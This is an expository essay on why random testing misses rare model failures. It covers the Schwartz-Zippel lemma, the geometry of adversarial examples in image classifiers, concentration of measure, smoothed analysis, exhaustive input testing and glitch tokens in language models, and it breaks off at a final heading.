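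The proof is by induction on the number of variables. A non-zero polynomial in one variable has at most $d$ zeros, so it is zero with probability at most $d/|S|$. With more variables, we write $r$ as a polynomial in $x_1$ whose coefficients are polynomials in the other variables, and let $x_1^i$ be the highest power with a non-zero coefficient. That coefficient has degree at most $d - i$, so by induction it vanishes with probability at most $(d-i)/|S|$. If it doesn't vanish, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree $i$ in $x_1$, which is zero with probability at most $i/|S|$. These two bounds add up to $d/|S|$. The bound cannot be improved in general, because the degree-ten polynomial $(x_1 - 1)(x_1 - 2)\cdots(x_1 - 10)$ is zero for exactly ten of the values from one to a million.

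Program testing was one of the lemma's original uses. According to *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2009), DeMillo and Lipton were working on program testing when they published an early version in 1978, and they left out a formal lemma to avoid putting off software engineers. Their approach works because the tester already knows that the program computes a low-degree polynomial. If such a program is wrong at one input, it is wrong at almost every input. A program that computes $q$ correctly except for a special case at one input no longer computes a low-degree polynomial, so random tests are still useless against it.

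*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) rules out exceptional cases using a theorem by Mityagin, which extends the null-set result to real analytic functions, meaning functions that equal their Taylor series near every point. Networks built from smooth curves such as the sigmoid are analytic, so two of them on the same connected domain either coincide or differ at almost every input. Networks built from ReLU are not analytic, and the tent function above is zero everywhere outside a tiny interval. Even for analytic functions, the difference may be too small to count as a failure. The function $e^{-(x-0.5)^2/w^2}$ is never zero, but with $w$ at one millionth it is below $10^{-43}$ at every point more than 0.00001 from 0.5. If the right output is 0 and the tester tolerates errors of up to one half, a uniform draw reveals a failure with probability below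 two in a million.

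## How thin the failures of image classifiers are

As the tent function in the last section illustrated, a continuous loss that is positive at one input is also positive on a small ball around it, so the failure is not an isolated point.

The same conclusion holds for a typical image classifier under the 0-1 loss that most benchmarks use, even though that loss is discontinuous. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let $m(x)$ be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, so that the classifier fails on $x$ when $m(x) > 0$. Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling compute continuous scores, so $m$ is continuous wherever the right answer stays the same. If the classifier fails on an image $x_0$ with $m(x_0) > 0$, and the right answer is the same for nearby images, it also fails on every image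 close enough to $x_0$.

A failure at exactly one point therefore needs a different kind of jump. Suppose a program computes the continuous score $|x - 0.5|$ for an input $x$ and accepts the input only if the score is above 0. If the program should accept every input, it fails only at 0.5, where the score equals the threshold. An exact-match rule ("if the input equals 0.5, stop") has the same effect, and so does a mishandled tie, as in the program that crashes on equal numbers. In an image classifier, exact ties between scores normally occur only on the thin surface that separates two classes.

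### The ball that continuity guarantees

Continuity alone gives no size for the ball. For that we need a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that $|m(x) - m(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. If the wrong class leads by $a$ at $x_0$, then

$$m(x) \ge a - L\,\|x - x_0\| > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x - x_0\| < a/L.$$

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed upper bounds on such constants for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and got values from 2.75 to 11. Ignoring the network's normalisation steps, the product of these bounds is about 790,000, and the difference between two scores can change $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast. If a wrong class leads by 10, the guaranteed radius is then only about 0.000009, with pixel values from 0 to 1. By the same inequality, a right class that leads by $a$ keeps its lead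 within $a/L$. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small bound would rule out nearby failures, though a large one does not prove that they exist.

Random sampling would almost never hit even a much larger ball. A ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions has volume $\pi^{n/2} r^n / \Gamma(n/2 + 1)$, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The cube of all possible images has volume 1, so the volume of a ball inside it is the chance that a uniformly random image lands in that ball.

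| Dimensions | Ball of radius 0.5 | Ball of radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.002 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{-70}$ | $2 \times 10^{-140}$ |
| 784 (28×28 grey image) | $10^{-889}$ | $10^{-1437}$ |
| 3,072 (32×32 colour image) | $10^{-4390}$ | $10^{-6538}$ |

The largest ball that fits inside the cube has radius 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions its volume is not zero, but it is too small for a tester ever to hit by chance.

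These volumes are only lower bounds, however, because the region of failure around $x_0$ contains the ball and may be vastly bigger. Its size in trained networks has to be measured, and the first guess was that it is very small.

### The conjecture of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example". They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, by minimising a combination of the size of the change and the network's loss for that label. For every network and image they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. One small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

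In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network could classify 98% of new images correctly yet misclassify inputs very close to each of them. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers", though they added that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Tanay and Griffin later doubted this explanation.

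The comparison with the rational numbers cannot hold literally for a network with continuous scores. The rationals contain no interval, but a network that is clearly wrong on one input is also wrong on a ball of inputs around it. Continuity therefore rules out a dense set of clear errors with measure zero, but it allows one with small positive measure. If we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the $k$-th one with an interval of length $0.001/2^k$, the intervals have a total length of at most 0.001, yet some lie arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. A continuous model could fail on exactly these intervals, with a failure rate of at most 0.1%.

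An experiment in the same paper is evidence against small, scattered pockets of failure. Szegedy and colleagues took the changes they had found for one digit network, which averaged about 0.06 per pixel, and scaled them up to 0.1 in the same direction. The network still misclassified every image, though the larger changes should often have passed out the other side if the pockets were small. A second network, trained on the other half of the data, misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 6% before scaling and under 3% for random noise of the same size. The wrong region seems to extend some way past the point nearest the original image, and different networks share much of it.

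### What errors in noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples can be explained without supposing an exotic set of inputs. They started from the ordinary mistakes that image classifiers make on pictures with random noise added.

Take a correctly classified image $x_0$ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. Suppose the boundary of the failure set is a flat plane at distance $d$ from $x_0$, so that every image beyond the plane fails. Such a set is called a half-space. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. The noisy image fails if this variable exceeds $d$, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where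 $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In their worked case, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the error rate is 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The dimension affects only the length of the noise, which is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. For the image, an attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than typical random noise, which causes an error only 1% of the time.

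Making the classifier more reliable in noise moves the plane away very slowly:

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 |
| about $10^{-669}$ | 5.54 |

Developers would have to reach the error rate in the last row for the nearest error to be as far away as a typical noisy image. The argument requires the failures to have positive probability. At an error rate of exactly zero, the formula has no finite value, so a failure set with probability zero could lie at any distance.

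Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, and searched for the nearest error by following the gradient of the loss. On several models for CIFAR-10 (a set of 32×32 colour photographs) and ImageNet (a much larger collection), the distance to that error was close to the half-space prediction for most images.

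The formula does not always fit. The classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A noise test can therefore miss an error ten times nearer than the one predicted from its results. A digit classifier trained on adversarial examples departed from the formula in the other direction, becoming more resistant to small targeted changes but no more accurate in noise.

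The paper also uses a theorem that, unlike the flat model, holds for a failure set of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a failure set has probability $\mu < 1/2$ under the noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the set is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when the set is a half-space. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, for any network. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean image is also near an error. The evidence for that is the experimental fit.

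### Why random changes rarely find the error

The half-space formula also explains why a tester can try many random changes around an image and find no failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the version for changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $s$, in its work on probabilistic robustness, which tolerates a small share of failing perturbations. In high dimensions, a plane that cuts off a fraction $\rho$ of the ball lies at distance about $(s/\sqrt{n})\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ from the centre. For $n = 3{,}072$ and $\rho = 1\%$, this distance is about 4% of the radius. If the plane instead lies at half the radius, a random change has a chance below $10^{-190}$ of crossing it.

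Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how thin these failures are in trained networks. For each image, they found a successful adversarial change, then tried 2,000 random changes from balls whose radius was a multiple of that change's length. Each CIFAR-10 network distinguished two classes, and the ImageNet networks distinguished 1,000.

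| Share of test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet50) | ImageNet (VGG19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversarial change succeeds | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Of those, any of 2,000 random changes succeeds, radius 2 times as large | 0.17% | not measured | not measured |
| Radius 5 times as large | 2.6% | not measured | not measured |
| Radius 10 times as large | 41% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The 41% figure is far higher than a flat boundary would give. With a radius ten times the distance to the plane, one random change in 3,072 dimensions should cross it with probability about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so at least one of 2,000 changes should cross it for roughly one image in 30,000. Curved boundaries could explain the difference. The attack could also have missed the nearest error and overestimated the distance, which would matter because the probability is extremely sensitive to distance. If the nearest error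 were half as far away as the one the attack found, the chance per change would rise to about 0.3%, and 2,000 changes would almost always find a failure. The experiment supports the broad claim that search beats random sampling by a huge factor, but it does not measure the volume of the failure set.

Researchers disagree about whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant gain and a large loss of accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which models the failing region near an image as a cap sliced off a ball, sides with the sceptics, arguing that a random direction is almost never adversarial. The half-space formula predicts a small gain, because cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest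 error.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs or compute the right label for every altered one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* by using an artificial task. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere it lies on. The point's distance from the centre determines the right label.

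"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its failure rate on the inner sphere was below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

They then searched for errors by moving a random point in the direction that increased the loss and returning it to its own sphere after each step, so that its correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors lay on the same surface as the test points, so the test distribution covered them. Because the network is continuous, each clear error lies in a small patch of errors with positive probability, but twenty million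 random draws were too few to hit one.

When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, which does not prove that there were none.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a theorem that links the error rate to the distance. If a model, of any kind, misclassifies a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of the inner sphere, then the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

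$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof starts from a known result that, among sets of a given area on a sphere, a cap around one pole is the farthest from a random point on average. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so almost all points lie near the equator. The edge of a cap that holds 1% of the area is therefore only $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ above the equator, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. A model that errs on 1% of such a sphere has errors close to nearly every point, wherever those errors are.

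The formula also gives a rough idea of how the errors in the 500-dimensional experiment were arranged. A single cap of errors at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 parts in 100,000 of the sphere, and 10 million random points would have hit it nearly 300 times, but in the experiment they hit no errors. The network's errors must therefore cover a much smaller area than that cap and be more spread out than a single cap of their own size.

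A simpler network on the same task shows that a model can be wrong in many directions and still pass a test on random points. It computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input, and classifies the input as "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients fell outside this range, yet a test on 10 million random points from each sphere again found no errors.

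Suppose that 499 coefficients are 0.8 and one is 1.2. For a point on the inner sphere, the sum is then $0.8 + 0.4 z_1^2$, which exceeds 1 only if $z_1^2 > 0.5$. A random point's squared length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the probability of this is below $10^{-75}$. The failure set consists of two caps with positive area. Random sampling will in practice never find them, but a tester who tries the point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ in the rotated coordinates will land in one.

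Training on the average loss can create such failures. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with every coefficient correct. Further training reduced the average loss but sharply raised the worst loss, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

### Concentration of measure and real photographs

The sphere theorem is a case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, any set that holds at least half of the probability has nearly all of the rest close by. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe a result by Shafahi and colleagues that applies this to the cube of images. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then the share of that class's images that it classifies correctly and that have no differently labelled image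 within distance $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest value of the class's density. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ the share would be below 3 in 10 million. Two random 32×32 colour images are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 2 is short.

Photographs of one kind of object, however, fill almost none of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume they fill by adding flipped, cropped and filtered copies of the images, then fitting a box around each class. For 32×32 pictures of vegetable seeds, the average estimate corresponds to a volume of about $e^{-0.8 \times 3072}$, or $10^{-1067}$. The density $U$ is then at least $10^{1067}$, and the bound stays above 100% until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 28, which is more than the distance between two random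 images, so the theorem is correct but implies nothing for such a class.

Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of handwritten digit images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of the images, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close, so part of the explanation must lie in the networks.

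In practice, adversarial examples become easier to make as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, with and without defences, on three sets of pictures at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. At each resolution they took the most robust network and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This figure fell from the lowest resolution to the highest by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and over 20 on AI-generated images. The number of pixel values grew by a factor of 39 over the same range, so the total distance to the error rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7. They leave open whether geometry, data or network design is responsible.

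Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so training cannot be their whole cause. For a fully connected network with suitable activation functions and an even number $d$ of inputs, a change of relative length $\tau/\sqrt{d-2}$ flips the sign of the output with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, unless the output was exactly zero. With 3,072 inputs and $\tau = 12$, a change of 22% of the image's length is enough about 98% of the time. For convolutional networks, $d$ counts the channels at each position, and a colour photograph has only three, so the theorem guarantees little for the first layer of an ordinary image classifier.

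### Near everything, but how large?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the regions that image classifiers get wrong are enormous. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient upward until the confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of the same class spread over 10 to 20, depending on the method.

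Most of these images are static with a confident label, which shows how much a test on photographs leaves out. The dimension is weaker evidence about volume. If the network is continuous, the set of images with "confidence above 90%" is open, so it has the full 3,072 dimensions if it contains even one image. The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which compares the spread of the samples in different directions. It does not change if the whole set shrinks a thousandfold, so a tiny ball would also have a participation ratio of 3,072. The samples also began as static from all over the cube, and a short climb in confidence would preserve most of that spread. The result shows that confident errors can be reached from almost any starting point, which is compatible with either a large region or a thin one that passes close to everything.

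Salvatore and colleagues do have a reason to take the dimension seriously, because across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. Even the most robust networks had sets whose dimension was still far from that of photographs. A toy calculation also suggests that dimension matters. A random image has an expected squared distance of at least about $(3072 - d)/6$ from a random $d$-dimensional ellipsoid. With $d = 20$ that is 509, about the same as between two random images, but for a full-dimensional ellipsoid of the size they considered it falls to around 50.

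The shape of the failure set near an image matters as much as its volume. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) define the "adversarial volume" of an image as the volume of wrongly classified images within a fixed distance of it. The same volume can be a thin filament that reaches almost to the image or a compact ball near the limit of that distance. Adding random noise to an attacked image will usually move it out of a filament but not out of a ball. A filter that pulls images back towards natural ones works better against the ball.

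In one set of tests, adding noise during both training and use raised a small network's accuracy under a standard attack from 0.2% to 25.5%, and adding noise and then filtering raised it to 36.5%. This fits the idea that many errors lie in narrow regions. But part of the gain came from the noise disrupting the attack. Against an attack designed to allow for randomness, accuracy was 12.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with noise and filtering.

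### Which failures are null and which are tiny

When a search finds an adversarial example that a continuous network scores clearly higher for the wrong class than for the right one, the network also misclassifies all images close enough to it, so the failure set has positive volume. The failure rate is then positive under any distribution whose density is positive around that image, though it may be $10^{-75}$ or less.

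Image classifier failures that fill a volume of pixel space can still have probability zero under a benchmark's test distribution. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 66 million pictures of curves from a few parameters and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Controlling the generator let them search for errors among genuine curve pictures by altering the parameters, or among all pictures by altering the pixels. The network scored 98.75% on ordinary test pictures, 94.8% under the most effective parameter search, and 12.9% under faint changes to the pixels. Genuine curve pictures form a surface in pixel space, and nearly all the pixel errors lay off it. A test that draws only from this surface therefore gives those errors probability zero, however much of pixel space they fill. Adding pixel noise to the test pictures would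 give the errors positive probability, though perhaps too little to observe.

Failures with exactly zero volume still come from ties, thresholds and equality checks, which are usually in the software around a network. An example would be a rule that rejects images whose average brightness is exactly 0.5. Even the distinction between zero and positive volume is less clear for stored images, because each pixel value is normally one of 256 levels. Neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, so the ball of radius 0.000009 around AlexNet's error, where continuity guarantees failure, contains no other stored image. Continuity therefore guarantees only one failure among stored images, and there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32×32 colour images.

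## Text and other finite inputs

Text and numerical inputs, like stored images, come in finite numbers. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a 32-bit number in a program has only a few billion possible bit patterns. One objection to the argument so far is therefore that measure zero is irrelevant to computers, because no smooth distribution over such inputs exists, any single input can have positive probability, and a large enough random test will eventually draw it.

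The objection is correct about the definitions, but it helps testers only if they can run a test that large, which is usually infeasible for text.

### Every distribution over text consists of point masses

We can list all finite strings of tokens, shortest first. The probability of a set $A$ of strings is then a sum over its members,

$$P(A) = \sum_{x \in A} P(\{x\}),$$

so the smooth and singular-continuous parts of Lebesgue's decomposition are both zero. This rules out an exact copy of the failure at 0.5, a point inside the support, because a string with probability zero is always outside it.

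No uniform distribution exists over strings of unlimited length. Probabilities must sum to one, but if every string had the same probability $c$, the sum would be infinite for $c > 0$ and zero for $c = 0$. Any method of generating random text therefore makes some strings more likely than others. Under any distribution, at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more, because the probabilities of more than a million such strings would sum to more than one.

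A uniform distribution does exist once we fix the length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts is

$$100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}.$$

The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models has 201,088 entries, which raises the count to about $10^{530}$. Some of these sequences spell the same text, but the number of distinct texts is still extremely large. If a model failed on one of the $10^{500}$ prompts, a tester who had run a trillion random prompts per second since the Big Bang would have had a less than $10^{-470}$ chance of finding it.

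### Three finite substitutes for measure zero

When inputs are finite, a failure set can have some properties of a zero-volume set without having the others, so a tester has to say which of three conditions it meets.

A failing input may lie outside the support of the test distribution. *Reversible Foundations*, a 2026 training report on a 120-billion-parameter language model, gives an example. The model's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens included the native numerals of Indic scripts, but these never occurred in the training text, which used the digits 0 to 9 even in Indic passages. If a tester had drawn prompts from that text, a model that failed on every native numeral would have scored the same as one that handled them all. The developers found the gap by counting how often each vocabulary entry occurred, and changed the data.

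The failure set may instead have a positive probability $p$ that is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. The chance that a test includes at least one failure is then at most $np$.

*MinGram* (2026), a paper on tokenizers, counts tokens in a corpus of about 7 billion. The fragment "impse", presumably left over from "glimpse", occurs six times, a frequency of about $8 \times 10^{-10}$. A benchmark of 10,000 prompts with 100 tokens each has a million tokens, so if its text resembles the corpus, the probability that it includes "impse" is below 0.1%. If each prompt with "impse" added a loss of a billion, the true average loss would be about 84 per prompt, yet more than 99.9% of such benchmarks would record no loss from it.

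The remaining condition concerns a whole class of distributions. On a finite set, every distribution has a density relative to the uniform distribution $U$, even a point mass, so merely having a density excludes nothing. A cap on the density does. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) calls a distribution $P$ "$\sigma$-smooth" if every measurable set $A$ satisfies

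$$P(A) \le \frac{U(A)}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, only the uniform distribution qualifies, and smaller values allow more concentration. Suppose a program takes one 32-bit number and fails on ten of the $2^{32}$ possible inputs. Then $U(F)$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$, and the failure rate is at most $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ under every distribution with $\sigma = 0.001$. The cap also limits the probability of each input to $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$. If 1% of users enter exactly 0.5, their distribution exceeds the cap and the bound doesn't apply.

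| Property on the continuum | $F$ outside the support | $P(F)$ far below $1/n$ | $U(F)$ small, density capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ leaves the exact average unchanged | Yes | Nearly, if losses are moderate | Changes it by at most $U(F)/\sigma$ for losses from 0 to 1 |
| No number of draws reaches $F$ | Yes | No: about $3/P(F)$ draws reach it with 95% probability | Not in general |
| Severity is irrelevant | Yes | No | No |
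| True for a whole class of distributions | No | No | Yes, all those with the same cap |

The cap comes from the theory of online learning, in which an adversary may choose each new input after seeing how the learner handled the earlier ones. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that if the adversary must draw each input from a $\sigma$-smooth distribution, the learner's guarantees are nearly as good as for an ordinary random sample. Without the cap, the adversary could put all the probability on the one input the learner gets wrong.

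For text, a cap relative to the uniform distribution is nearly useless. If 1% of users send the same 100-token prompt, $\sigma$ can be at most $10^{-498}$, and the bound on the failure rate is 100% for any failure set of 100 or more prompts. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) allows any base distribution, not just the uniform one, so a tester can use the test distribution itself. Then no input may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as common in deployment as in testing. If 3,000 independent test draws without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, and no input is more than ten times as common in deployment, the deployed failure rate is at most 1%.

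That guarantee is useful, but a sample can't confirm the factor of ten for inputs too rare to appear in it. If users send even one input that the test distribution excludes, no positive $\sigma$ satisfies the cap. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) notes that weaker conditions can replace the strict cap, and that it matters whether the learner knows the base distribution.

### Testing every input

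A computer can test every input in a finite space if the space is small enough. A 32-bit number, for example, has $2^{32} = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$ possible bit patterns. The test code of the programming language Rust includes a generator that goes through every bit pattern of a floating-point type. According to its comments, the run takes about an hour for 32-bit numbers and is infeasible for any larger type. LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, has an exhaustive test that compares its 32-bit exponential function with a high-precision reference in every rounding mode.

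Such a test finds any isolated failure, but the failure can be hard to notice in the score. A program that is wrong only at 0.5 would score 99.99999998%, so the tester has to read the list of failures. The method also needs a trusted source of correct answers and a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

A function of two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, about 18 quintillion. At the pace of the Rust test, one machine would need about 490,000 years to try them all, and a test a thousand times faster would still need 490 years. Checking such a function on every input therefore requires proof or some knowledge of the program's structure.

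The input space of a language model is far larger still, but a tester can cover a small part of it completely. The models discussed below have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 entries, so a tester can try every entry in a fixed prompt, such as a request to repeat it. Such scans reveal thousands of failures in a single model.

### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a language model behave abnormally. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) recounts that Rumbelow and Watkins found the first ones in 2023. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When users asked GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", with a leading space, it produced "jndl" or "JDL" instead. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that the token comes from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum for counting.

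Larger and newer models have these failures too. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model with 685 billion parameters, to repeat "Azalera", and it answered "saysay". It also gave the length of the nine-letter string "Kapunoang" as 3. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, describe a model that mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts. The model answered correctly when they wrote "fort awesome". Text lacks the guarantee that continuity gives for images, so adding a single space can turn a failure into a success.

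These errors also affect ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the model to answer a question about the thing the token named, copy a text and complete a piece of code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

### How a token can miss its training

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) simplifies this to a rule that a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the tokenizer's data. One unusual source can therefore create a token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeats a run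 of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds that variable names and their parts make up 44% of that model's under-trained tokens, and attributes this to tokenizers overfitting large code repositories.

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a smaller dataset. If a string is common in that dataset but rare in the model's own training data, it can get a vocabulary entry even though the model trains on almost no examples of it. Land and Bartolo's counts support this explanation. They confirmed only 10 severely under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same data as its tokenizer. They confirmed more than 170 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data.

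Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. In the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", according to Tang and colleagues. Once the merge is complete, the model receives the longer token instead of the fragment. A string can therefore be common in text while its token is rare, which would explain why the token "impse" occurs only six times in 7 billion tokens.

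Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it. Many models keep separate tables of vectors for input and output. If a token never appears in training, its input vector receives no corrections, but it may still be subject to weight decay, a routine that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, write the length of the vector $e$ after $T$ steps as

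$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. For the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, this predicts that a vector with an initial length near 1 shrinks to between 2 and 5 trillionths. Of the 251 near-zero vectors in the released model, 250 have lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths.

This shrinkage makes under-trained tokens easy to find for anyone who has the model's weights. Land and Bartolo rank the vocabulary by embedding length or a related measure, take the most suspicious 2%, and prompt the model to repeat each candidate. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% even in prompts that make repetition very likely. In OLMo, testing only the suspicious 2% found 175 of the 191 tokens found by testing the whole vocabulary. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language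 Models* (2024) instead uses the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster in the embedding space, and *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that make the model's output unusually uncertain. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) recovered a known glitch token of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from the output table alone, without running the model.

### How many there are

The answer depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo typically confirm between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues use a broader test from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They ask a model to repeat, spell and count the characters of every entry in its vocabulary, and a single wrong answer makes the entry a glitch token. Across ten models, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the entries fail. Five of the ten show the range:

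| Model | Vocabulary | Fail to repeat | Fail at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |

The gap between strict and loose counts is largest for Llama 2. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter base model. Fan and colleagues asked the chat version to repeat 31,771 tokens once each and counted 4,743 failures. Most of those tokens probably did appear in training. A small model can fail to repeat an odd string for other reasons, and a single inexact reply counted as a failure.

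Tang and colleagues have evidence that the way the text is split causes many of the failures in their broader count. They kept the text and the model the same but replaced each glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same string. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average. That figure is somewhat generous because they searched for the best split of each token. When they only undid the last merge, they repaired about 40%.

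### Why ordinary prompts miss them

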